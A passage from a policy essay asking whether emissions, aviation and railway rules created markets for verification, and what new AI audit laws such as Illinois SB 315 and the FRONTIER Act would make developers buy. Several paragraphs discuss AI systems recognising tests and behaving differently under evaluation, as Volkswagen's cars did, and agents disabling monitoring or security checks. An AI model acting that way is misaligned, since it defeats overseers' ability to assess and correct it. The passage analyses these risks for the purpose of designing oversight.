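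The market was still risky for suppliers. The 1979 rule covered only new or heavily modified plants, so power companies kept old ones running and bought fewer scrubbers than vendors had expected. In the 1980s suppliers expected a law that would require cheaper, less effective "dry" scrubbers at every plant, and patenting peaked in 1988, a year after the most serious attempt to pass such a law. The law that passed in 1990 introduced tradable pollution permits instead. Many plants switched to low-sulphur coal, and the expected market for dry scrubbers disappeared.

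### Cheaper or cleaner?

Patent counts do not show whether inventions reduced pollution. Popp (2001) tested whether they did in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, using data on 180 scrubbers. Before 1990, most new coal plants had to install a scrubber that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide, and they gained nothing by removing more. After 1990, a plant that removed more could sell its spare permits.

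Of the scrubbers installed under the 90% rule, 44% removed exactly 90% and only 17% removed more. Nearly all the rest were at plants whose emissions were low enough to qualify for a 70% standard. Of the 26 scrubbers installed under the 1990 law, 73% removed at least 95%.

Popp then asked whether patents accounted for the difference. He measured the knowledge available in year t as

Kₜ = Σₛ e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s+1))) × Pₜ₋ₛ

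where Pₜ₋ₛ is the number of patents granted s years earlier. The first factor makes old patents gradually obsolete, and the second gives new ones time to spread, so a patent has its greatest effect after about four years. At that point a typical patent from before 1990 had raised removal rates by just 0.0003 percentage points, and one from the 1990s by 0.024 points. With about 66 patents a year, the later figure comes to roughly 1.6 points for each year's inventions.

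The earlier patents did save money, each cutting a scrubber's annual operating cost by about $4,077 from an average of $3.05 million after four years. Companies had to meet a fixed target, and inventors found cheaper ways to do it.

Taylor and colleagues give the permit system less credit. They point out that the best scrubbers could already remove 95% by 1989 and that most of the improvement in performance and cost came before the 1990 law. Total patenting did not rise after the law either. The two studies are compatible if vendors could build a 95% scrubber in the 1980s but American plants had no reason to buy one. Popp's comparison rests on only 26 later scrubbers, so his estimates for the 1990s are somewhat uncertain. The 44% that landed exactly on the target is harder to dismiss.

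### Invention or spread?

The converter and the scrubber both existed before the 1970 law, and London had scrubbers 44 years earlier. American regulators created demand for these devices by requiring companies to buy them, and inventors then made them far more reliable and less expensive.

Controls on nitrogen oxides from power plants show a similar pattern in several countries. Hounshell and his co-authors found in patents from Japan, Germany and the United States that innovation occurred only after governments had imposed strict rules. Popp (2004), in *International Innovation and Diffusion of Air Pollution Control Technologies*, found that companies in countries that regulated later still invented at home, even when foreign inventors had already worked extensively on the same technology. American inventors drew heavily on earlier foreign patents. The rules therefore caused invention, but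 much of it adapted and improved existing ideas.

For alignment, this suggests that a mandate would most help methods that already work in a laboratory but are too unreliable or expensive for routine use. The cases give much less reason to expect that a mandate would produce a basic theory that is still missing.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Emissions rules also created a market for ways to cheat the tests. Volkswagen equipped about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The software was cheap, while real compliance would have made the cars more expensive or less attractive to drive.

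The official test followed a fixed schedule in a laboratory, so software could recognise it. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars in ordinary driving on American roads, using portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars passed the official test in a California regulator's laboratory.

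Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, which did little to help. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The scandal has since cost the company more than €30 billion. The regulators' power to hold up a product seems to have led to the admission after months of questions had failed, as with the invented coding agent in the last section.

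Emissions rules had not created a customer for the measurement that exposed Volkswagen, which a nonprofit paid for. Carmakers had to pay for the official test and had no reason to pay for a more revealing one. The European Union changed this from 2017 by adding on-road tests to the approval process for new models. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that who chooses and pays the inspector can matter as much as the instrument the inspector uses.

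An AI system that recognises a test could pass it as Volkswagen's cars did, by behaving differently while being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write their defeat device, but an AI system might learn this behaviour in training without anybody intending it, so its developer could submit misleading evidence in good faith. It would help if an outsider compared the model's behaviour in ordinary use with its behaviour in official tests. But a car emits nitrogen oxides on every drive, while a badly aligned agent might misbehave only in a rare situation that has not yet come up, so the comparison could miss it.

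### How alignment compares

A regulator can measure the grams of pollution from a car without understanding its engine, yet Volkswagen still fooled regulators for years. Assessors can measure alignment this way only for narrow behaviours they can count, such as an AI switching off a security check.

In 1970 chemists also knew the reaction they needed, which turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, and the remaining problem was to make it happen cheaply and reliably in millions of cars. Regulators can still misjudge how hard such a problem is. A 1990 California rule required carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, but the state had to scale it back because, as ITIF notes, carmakers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable cost. Nobody knows what a general solution to alignment would look like, or whether one exists, so a law that demanded one would be a much bigger gamble than the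 1970 limits.

Alignment already has some potential suppliers in outside research groups, and a mandate might draw in companies from neighbouring fields, as the Clean Air Act drew in catalyst makers. These suppliers would be in a weaker position, because a catalyst company could buy a car and test its product on it, while an alignment company depends on the developer for access. Their market might also be much smaller. There were few carmakers too, but they needed a converter for every car. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell cite an EPA estimate of about $746 a car for the 90% cut in emissions, so each million cars brought in roughly $746 million of sales. An AI developer might buy only one assessment for a model that serves a hundred million people. To give suppliers a comparable income, a law would have to require repeated purchases, for instance after every major update or for as long as a model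 remains in use.

Governments could meet the last requirement, a credible threat, without any scientific advance. They would need the legal power to stop a release and rules that make delays hard to get. The EPA's experience suggests keeping an interim target in force when the final one is postponed. The regulator must be able to tell whether a developer has met the interim target. For now, such a target could cover countable failures, such as the coding agent's, but not alignment as a whole.

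## Did aviation and railway rules create a market for software verification?

Aviation and railway authorities have to rely on evidence from the maker to judge whether software is safe, because no instrument can measure its safety the way one can measure exhaust emissions. AI regulators would mostly be in the same position. The aviation industry published its first standard for airborne software in 1982, long enough ago to see who has bought what kinds of verification since.

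### How regulators certify airborne software

The standard is DO-178. RTCA, an American advisory body of government and industry, writes it with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. They published version B in 1992 and version C in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178 as a way of meeting the law, although the standard is not itself a law. The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) also accepts it, in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. Manufacturers may propose another way, but they would have to convince the regulator that it was as good, so almost all of them use DO-178.

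The manufacturer first works out the worst thing that a failure of the software could do. The answer sets the software's level, and the level sets the amount of work:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
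| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No coverage requirement |

An objective is something the developer has to show, for example that the code meets the detailed requirements. At level A, someone other than the author has to check 30 of the 71 objectives, though that person can work for the same company.

Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and at least one of two sensors detects that the wheels are spinning. These three conditions can combine in eight ways. At level C, the tests only have to run this code once. At level B, they have to cover both outcomes, allowing reverse thrust and refusing it. At level A, they have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes four well-chosen combinations. A decision with ten conditions can take as few as 11 tests, instead of the 1,024 needed to try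 every combination.

These rules directly created customers for tools that run tests and measure coverage. LDRA, which sells such tools, says it has participated extensively in the work on DO-178. Tool suppliers know what is practical, but they also have an interest in keeping the requirements their products satisfy.

A company that relies on a tool's output without fully checking it must also qualify the tool by producing evidence that it is trustworthy. A companion document, DO-330, sets five levels of qualification, according to the documentation site arc42. A tool that writes code could insert an error, so the requirements for it are stricter than for a tool that could only miss one. A supplier can prepare most of this evidence once and sell it to every customer, but a university with a promising prototype rarely has the money to prepare it.

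DO-178C also came with a supplement, DO-333, on formal methods, which use a mathematical model of a program to prove something about every possible input. A developer can get credit for a proof in place of some tests and reviews if the method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The developer must also justify the assumptions behind the proof and still run some tests on the real hardware.

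### Three billion hours without a failure

For a catastrophic failure, regulators conventionally want a rate below one in a billion flight hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours of testing is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To claim with 95% confidence that a program's failure rate λ is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tester must run it for T hours without a failure, where T is long enough that a program with λ = 10⁻⁹ would have at most a 5% chance of passing. That gives T = ln 20 / 10⁻⁹, or about three billion hours. The test would take 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on ten thousand. It would have to start over after any bug fix, because the fix changes the program.

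Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, used the same model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) to argue that no practical amount of testing can show that software meets such targets. They also examined two popular shortcuts.

One method was to extrapolate from the rate at which a program improves as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

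The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion (3p², where p is 10⁻⁶). But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. When researchers compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing can't establish independence either. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as independence predicts, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

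AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, whereas Butler and Finelli assumed that a tester could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive flight system. The three million trials required in the earlier coding agent example are therefore quite feasible.

A proof can rule out a kind of error completely if its assumptions hold, but measuring how often those assumptions fail runs into the same problem, so proof does not supply the missing failure rate. Butler and Finelli accept this, and say that any choice between formal verification and voting programs at these levels must rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. DO-178 avoids the problem by requiring more verification where a failure would be worse, rather than a measured failure rate for software. It does not specify how much each extra objective improves safety.

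### Who paid for Astrée

One of the best-known proof tools in aviation uses abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1976 and 1977, before DO-178 existed. The tool calculates a range that is certain to contain every value a variable could take, though the range may be too wide. If the calculated range for a divisor is 3 to 10, the program can't divide by zero at that point. If the range is −1 to 10, the tool raises an alarm, which may be false because the divisor might never be zero when the program runs.

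A French team including Patrick and Radhia Cousot began to build the analyser Astrée in November 2001. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* lists the project's backers as the school itself, the national research centre CNRS and, from 2007, the computing institute INRIA. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues also acknowledge support from a French state programme for software research. Two years after work began, Astrée proved in 80 minutes that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of code, contained no run-time errors, such as division by zero or numbers too large for the computer to store. The proof did not rule out other faults, such as code that steers the aircraft the wrong way.

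Airbus was interested because of cost. *Astrée* (2007), by the Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris, says that verification made up a large part of the cost of avionics software, and that testing would hardly scale to bigger programs at a reasonable price. The engineers ran the Astrée tool on a program of about 200,000 lines and got 467 alarms, each of which someone had to investigate. The research team added a setting that cut this to 327, and the engineers then cut it to 11 by having the tool treat certain cases separately. One of the 11 was a real error, a possible division by zero. The engineers eventually reached zero alarms.

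DO-178B did not require any of this, but it did make Airbus verify its software thoroughly. That made a cheaper method worth buying, much as a fixed pollution limit had made cheaper scrubbers attractive. The official supplement for formal methods came eight years after the A340 proof, so it rewarded a practice that one manufacturer had already adopted.

The commercial market also came late. The German company AbsInt has sold Astrée since December 2009. It reports uses outside aviation, including the automatic docking software of a European cargo spacecraft in 2008. But Delmas and Souyris warned that such a tool needs a "one-to-one customer-supplier relationship", in which the customer reveals how its programs work and the supplier keeps adapting the tool as those programs change. Public money continued to pay for work on the harder problems after Astrée became a product. ANR's *INS*, a page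 from the French research funding agency, describes a follow-on project, which included Airbus, on software that runs several tasks at once.

SCADE has had broader commercial success, though it proves less about the software. It grew out of Lustre, a programming language that researchers in Grenoble designed in the 1980s. Engineers describe a control system in diagrams, and SCADE turns them into code. Because its code generator is qualified under DO-178, aircraft makers such as Airbus can skip much of the work of checking the code against the diagrams, so the standard gives them a direct financial reason to buy SCADE. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, calls such methods "semi-formal", since they offer automatic checks and code generation but not proof.

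### A metro operator that insisted on proof

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, learned to distrust testing in the late 1980s. Its first software-based train control system, SACEM, passed validation, but trials on the line then revealed unsafe behaviour. Experts including Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the B method, checked the program with hand proofs and found safety bugs that the tests had missed.

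With B, engineers write a precise specification and turn it into code in small steps. At each step, supporting software generates proof obligations, which are statements that must be true for the new version to do what the previous one did. In 1993 RATP paid to turn this supporting software into an industrial product, Atelier B. It then required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use B for the safety-critical software of line 14, a driverless line that opened in 1998.

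ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, report that the project generated 27,800 proof obligations. The tools proved most of them automatically and left 8.1%, or about 2,250, to people. The developers did no unit testing of the safety-critical parts, although they still tested the assembled system. According to Bonvoisin, the software never needed a modification once the line was in service.

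The demand came from the buyer, RATP. CLEARSY, which sells Atelier B, acknowledges in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* that the tool would not exist without RATP. Valancogne (2012), in *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software*, also credits large investments by the national railway SNCF and the transport research institute INRETS. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, appeared in 2001, three years after line 14 opened.

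Accounts differ on what that standard required. ter Beek and colleagues call formal methods "mandatory" under it for the most critical software, while Bonvoisin says it highly recommended them but allowed processes based entirely on tests. Bonvoisin's account fits what the suppliers did. In the early 2000s only two of them, Alstom and Siemens (which had absorbed Matra), used B. European procurement law then prevented RATP from requiring B, so it could only ask for B or a method with equal proving power, and some suppliers chose SCADE or other methods without proof. Those suppliers evidently would not pay for proof under a standard that recommended it but accepted tests.

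RATP responded by commissioning another tool, which could prove properties of software after a supplier had written it. It gave the tool to the suppliers Ansaldo and Thales, and from 2010 it also ran such proofs itself. Bonvoisin reports that every use found unsafe bugs that the supplier's validation had missed, and that replacing validation tests with proof cut the overall validation workload by about 25%. He ran the RATP division responsible for this work, so he is not a neutral source, but RATP would have had little reason to keep funding the method if it found nothing.

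The railway market for verification grew. Alstom used the B method in a train control product that now runs on more than 100 lines worldwide. After a New York project, Siemens concluded that developing with B cost less overall than conventional methods. Several specialist firms now offer proof services to the railways, and Bonvoisin says a shortage of skilled people has ended. However, ter Beek and colleagues report that industrial use of the original B method has declined outside the railways, because it needs expertise and the proofs are expensive.

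RATP would have suffered directly from a crash, it employed people who could judge a proof, and it kept buying train control systems for decades. Few buyers of AI meet all three conditions. A defence ministry or a health service might, and it could write similar demands into its contracts without waiting for a general law.

### Did public research have to come before the TCAS mandate?

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a cleaner test of whether a mandate creates paying customers, because Congress ordered airlines to buy it. TCAS detects nearby aircraft by their radio transponders, and its main version, TCAS II, also tells pilots to climb or descend.

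In the 1950s, airlines began looking for a collision-avoidance device, and the search became more urgent after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. By the 1970s, companies had developed several. *Air Safety* (1988), a report by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, explains that each could detect only aircraft that carried the same system. The first airline to install one would have gained almost nothing, and the FAA concluded that these devices would need a federal mandate.

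In 1976 the FAA chose to develop a system that could detect the ordinary transponders already on about 65% of American aircraft. Much of the basic technology came from the FAA's technical centre and two contractors, MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Development took much longer than expected. In 1978 a collision near San Diego killed 144 people, as the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* recounts. In December 1987 Congress required TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system, on all airliners with more than 30 seats within four years.

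The first large order came slightly earlier, in November 1987, when Piedmont Airlines ordered 81 TCAS units. The FAA had proposed its own rule three months before. At the FAA's estimate of $60,000 to $100,000 each, the units would have cost between $4.9 million and $8.1 million. Piedmont had been testing the technology since 1981, so it may have wanted TCAS anyway, but no airline had placed such an order in the previous three decades.

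The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, examined whether the deadline was safe in *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989). It judged the technology feasible and found no fundamental flaw, but worried that airlines might discover a fault only after equipping their whole fleets. The report's first part, *TCAS Development and the Federal Role*, recommended equipping 15–30% of the fleet during 1990 and watching what happened. Congress later allowed the FAA to move the final deadline to the end of 1993.

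Public research clearly came before the mandate for TCAS II. The research may not have been necessary, since Congress could have mandated one of the industry's devices in the 1970s. But the FAA had found that those devices had severe limitations in crowded airspace, so an early mandate would have committed airlines to a worse product.

The FAA published performance standards for TCAS I, a simpler version for small airliners, in March 1987 and left the remaining development to industry. Nobody had yet built a production model. GAO observed that the proposed rule "identified the initial commercial market" and so strengthened industry's interest, and manufacturers later sold TCAS I. The most ambitious version, TCAS III, was meant to recommend turns as well. The 1987 law ordered the FAA to finish developing it, which the agency expected to take five years and $27 million. The FAA eventually gave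 up because engineers could not measure the direction of other aircraft accurately enough. A legal order worked when companies had a proven design to turn into a product, but not when a basic technical problem remained.

### Thin evidence and the 737 MAX

Critics of DO-178 argue that it regulates how software is written without good evidence that this makes aircraft safer. The standard has never explained why meeting its objectives should give enough confidence. An FAA report later reconstructed DO-178C's explicit or implied argument in a form similar to a safety case. This makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but it cannot show how many failures a given objective prevents. Almost all airliner software follows the standard, so researchers have no comparable fleet that doesn't use it.

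Another weakness is that software can meet its requirements and still be unsafe, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The code did what its requirements specified. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and had assumed that pilots would react quickly. Proving the code free of run-time errors with a tool like Astrée would not have prevented the crashes. The problem is worse for AI developers because nobody has yet written a requirement for "aligned" that is precise enough to check a model against.

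Boeing had also paid its own employees to do much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. American law allows this delegation, partly because the manufacturer has expertise that the agency lacks. A 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee found that some of these employees had failed to pass on safety concerns to the FAA. It also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure. The FAA kept the power to ground the aircraft, and it barred US airlines from flying the 737 MAX for 20 months.

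Defenders of the system point to its safety record. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that the worldwide risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The FAA delegated work throughout that time. Defenders also argue that investigators have never traced a fatal airliner crash to certified software that failed to meet its requirements. But there have been close calls. In 2008 an Airbus A330 dived twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people, after its flight computers mishandled false data from a faulty unit.

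The record is strong evidence that the whole system of aviation safety works. It is weaker evidence for DO-178, because engines, radar, collision warnings, pilot training and accident investigation also improved. The record can't confirm that any one program meets the official target. If 5,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year with identical software and had no software failure for ten years, the airlines could claim with 95% confidence that the software fails less than once in 50 million hours. They would need 200 years without a failure to claim less than once in a billion.

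## What must AI developers buy under the new audit laws?

Illinois's SB 315 will be the first US law to require AI developers to hire an outside auditor, starting January 1, 2028. California and New York only require developers to publish and file documents, which their own staff can write. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go much further and make the largest developers pay for an outside judgement of whether their safeguards are good enough.

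### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act's main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

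These companies must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Evading control is an alignment failure, so the law covers alignment.

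The auditor's job is narrower, because it is a compliance audit. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model tries to disable its monitoring, and to hold back any model that tries in more than 5% of the tests. The auditor has to check that the developer ran the tests and kept to the limit, but doesn't have to judge whether 5% is far too high or whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, such as whether a senior employee has the authority to enforce the framework.

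The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the text that passed the first chamber), only requires a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", along with any deviations, recommendations and the review of internal controls. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on audits, expects AI audits to go further, including by checking whether safeguards work. An auditor could do this, but the developer chooses the auditor and can pick one who does only what the Act requires.

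The same text requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although frontier AI has no equivalent of the standards that accountants use. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. An accounting firm that brings in a few researchers could probably qualify. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

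The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

A developer that fails to get an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, with revenue just over $500 million, the higher fine is 0.6% of annual revenue, or a little more than two days' sales. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.015%. Only the attorney general can sue to collect these fines. Under the engrossed text, a large developer only has to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it may operate a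 frontier model in Illinois. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Large companies often obey laws even when the fine is small, because they care about their reputation and their relations with governments. The Illinois law will therefore probably create some demand for audits. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. But the fines give developers little reason to pay for an expensive audit when a cheap one would satisfy the law.

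### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act use the same thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these two laws and the Illinois law as sharing one template. Developers must publish a framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious safety incidents. They have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

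Neither California nor New York requires an audit. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but California's legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. Developers still have to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They can comply by describing their existing arrangements, so this rule creates little new business for outside evaluators.

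*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies think tank, concludes that the strictest state proposals have failed, while more modest ones that mirror what the industry already does have become law. Such laws can force a careless developer to catch up with a careful one, but they are the opposite of technology-forcing rules because they set a target the industry has already met.

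Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with the suppliers. SB 813, from Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and a certified developer would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and meet standards of independence and conduct. That could help buyers avoid bad auditors, but the bill would not have required anyone to buy an audit.

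### Europe's outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, or 200 times the largest Illinois fine.

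The Act itself does not require these developers to hire outside evaluators, but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drew up for the Commission, requires it of companies that sign. Signing is voluntary but gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule on evaluators, and Meta refused to sign.

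Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model itself, which is closer to alignment research than checking whether a company followed its own framework. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looks for qualified evaluators early enough and finds none. The second exception reduces developers' duty to pay for evaluators when few exist, even though a shortage would normally attract new suppliers.

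The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Cooley notes that these rules require conformity assessments, which are checks of whether a system meets the legal requirements. Developers can do many of these assessments themselves.

### Regulatory markets

The FRONTIER Act depends on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to assess AI developers. The idea goes back at least to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark (then at OpenAI, later a co-founder of Anthropic) and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves aren't accountable to anyone.

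Under one proposal, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government revokes the licence of any that fails to deliver the results. For example, the government might decide that coding agents may switch off security checks in no more than one in a million tasks. One private regulator might rely on tests and another on monitoring the agents at work, and both could keep their licences if their clients' agents stayed within the limit.

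Under this design, a private regulator can adopt a better test immediately, which avoids the main problem with rules that prescribe a procedure. But the government has to be able to measure the result. It could do this for the coding agents by counting failures, but this would be much harder for catastrophes that have never happened.

### Two tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were among the sponsors who introduced the bill in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the 10²⁶ threshold and then divides developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

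| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| What it must buy | Annual compliance audit | Annual compliance audit and ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |
| Minimum number of reports a year | 1 | 3 |

The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, but the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a developer would have less freedom to write a lenient one. A well-funded company with no product, and so hardly any revenue, would not have to buy anything.

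In its adequacy assessment, the IVO must judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", including for models the developer uses only internally. The bill defines the acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion of benefits but could cause a disaster costing $5 trillion. If the chance of the disaster is 1%, the expected harm is $50 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 5%, the expected harm is $250 billion and it fails. The IVO would have to tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk for an event that has never occurred, and nobody has a reliable way to do this. The definition also, oddly, allows more risk from more valuable models. A model with $1 trillion of expected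 benefits would pass even with a 19% chance of the same disaster. In practice, an IVO would probably compare a developer's safeguards with the best ones in use and rely on judgement for the rest.

An IVO would have to report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it will respond to the recommendations, and a week later the IVO would sign an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The developer would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments, for instance after an accident or a major change to a model.

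The fines are up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a developer that refused to hire an IVO for a year could owe up to $365 million. That is about 22% of annual revenue for the smallest very large developer, which averages about $1.7 billion a year. Fines of this size should be more than enough to make companies buy assessments.

The bill would do more to make developers hire an independent verification organization (IVO) than to make them adopt good safeguards. It would fine a developer for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or not responding to its report, but not for having inadequate safeguards. It appears to let regulators decide when a developer must carry out the IVO's recommendations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, causing a delay like the $500 million one in the earlier example, but only if the model posed an imminent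 catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. If the IVO found only that the safety evidence was weak, the developer could still release the model.

### Losing a licence for obsolete methods

To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit a plan that sets out its tests, metrics and methods, and how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. Illinois has no comparable requirements for auditors, so an auditor there could do the same review every year.

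This rule gives an IVO a direct reason to pay for research. Suppose an IVO's licence is worth $50 million in future profit, but it relies on behavioural tests that new models are learning to recognise. If better methods would cut the chance of losing the licence from 30% to 10%, they are worth $10 million to the IVO. It could do the research itself or hire specialists, since the bill allows IVOs to subcontract parts of an assessment. A small research group could sell its work without getting its own licence, but it would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest, so groups that accept money from AI companies might not qualify.

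The strength of the threat depends on whether the Under Secretary is able and willing to carry it out. Someone in the government has to notice that a method no longer works, which takes the same expertise as developing a better one. The bill provides for panels of outside experts to advise on licences. But if there were only two IVOs, revoking one licence could leave half of the largest developers without an assessor. The Under Secretary would be under strong pressure to let the IVO continue, much as regulators were under pressure to relax the 1970s emissions deadlines.

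An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This encourages IVOs to look hard for problems, but also to protect themselves with long lists of warnings.

The bill has another weakness as a way of forcing new technology, because the duty to hire an IVO starts at the earliest one year after the first licence. The Under Secretary may license an IVO only after finding every part of its plan adequate to ensure acceptable safety. If no existing method were good enough, an Under Secretary who applied this standard strictly would license nobody, and the duty would never begin. California's "technology-following" emissions policy of the 1960s had a similar weakness. The Under Secretary could still license IVOs by accepting the best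 methods available, but IVOs would then begin by selling existing techniques.

Supporters are more optimistic about suppliers. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, expects the bill to build "a competitive marketplace". The bill would also require the government to report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps competitors out, which suggests that its sponsors are less sure.

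### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the developers' models, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

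The draft doesn't require evaluators to hold licences or meet any standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research organisation, warned that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft also lacks the FRONTIER Act's main incentive for research, which is that evaluators can lose their licences for using obsolete methods. In the regulatory markets that an Anthropic co-founder proposed in 2019, by contrast, the government would control private regulators through their licences.

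Anthropic's draft would also make it harder to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue the order directly. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

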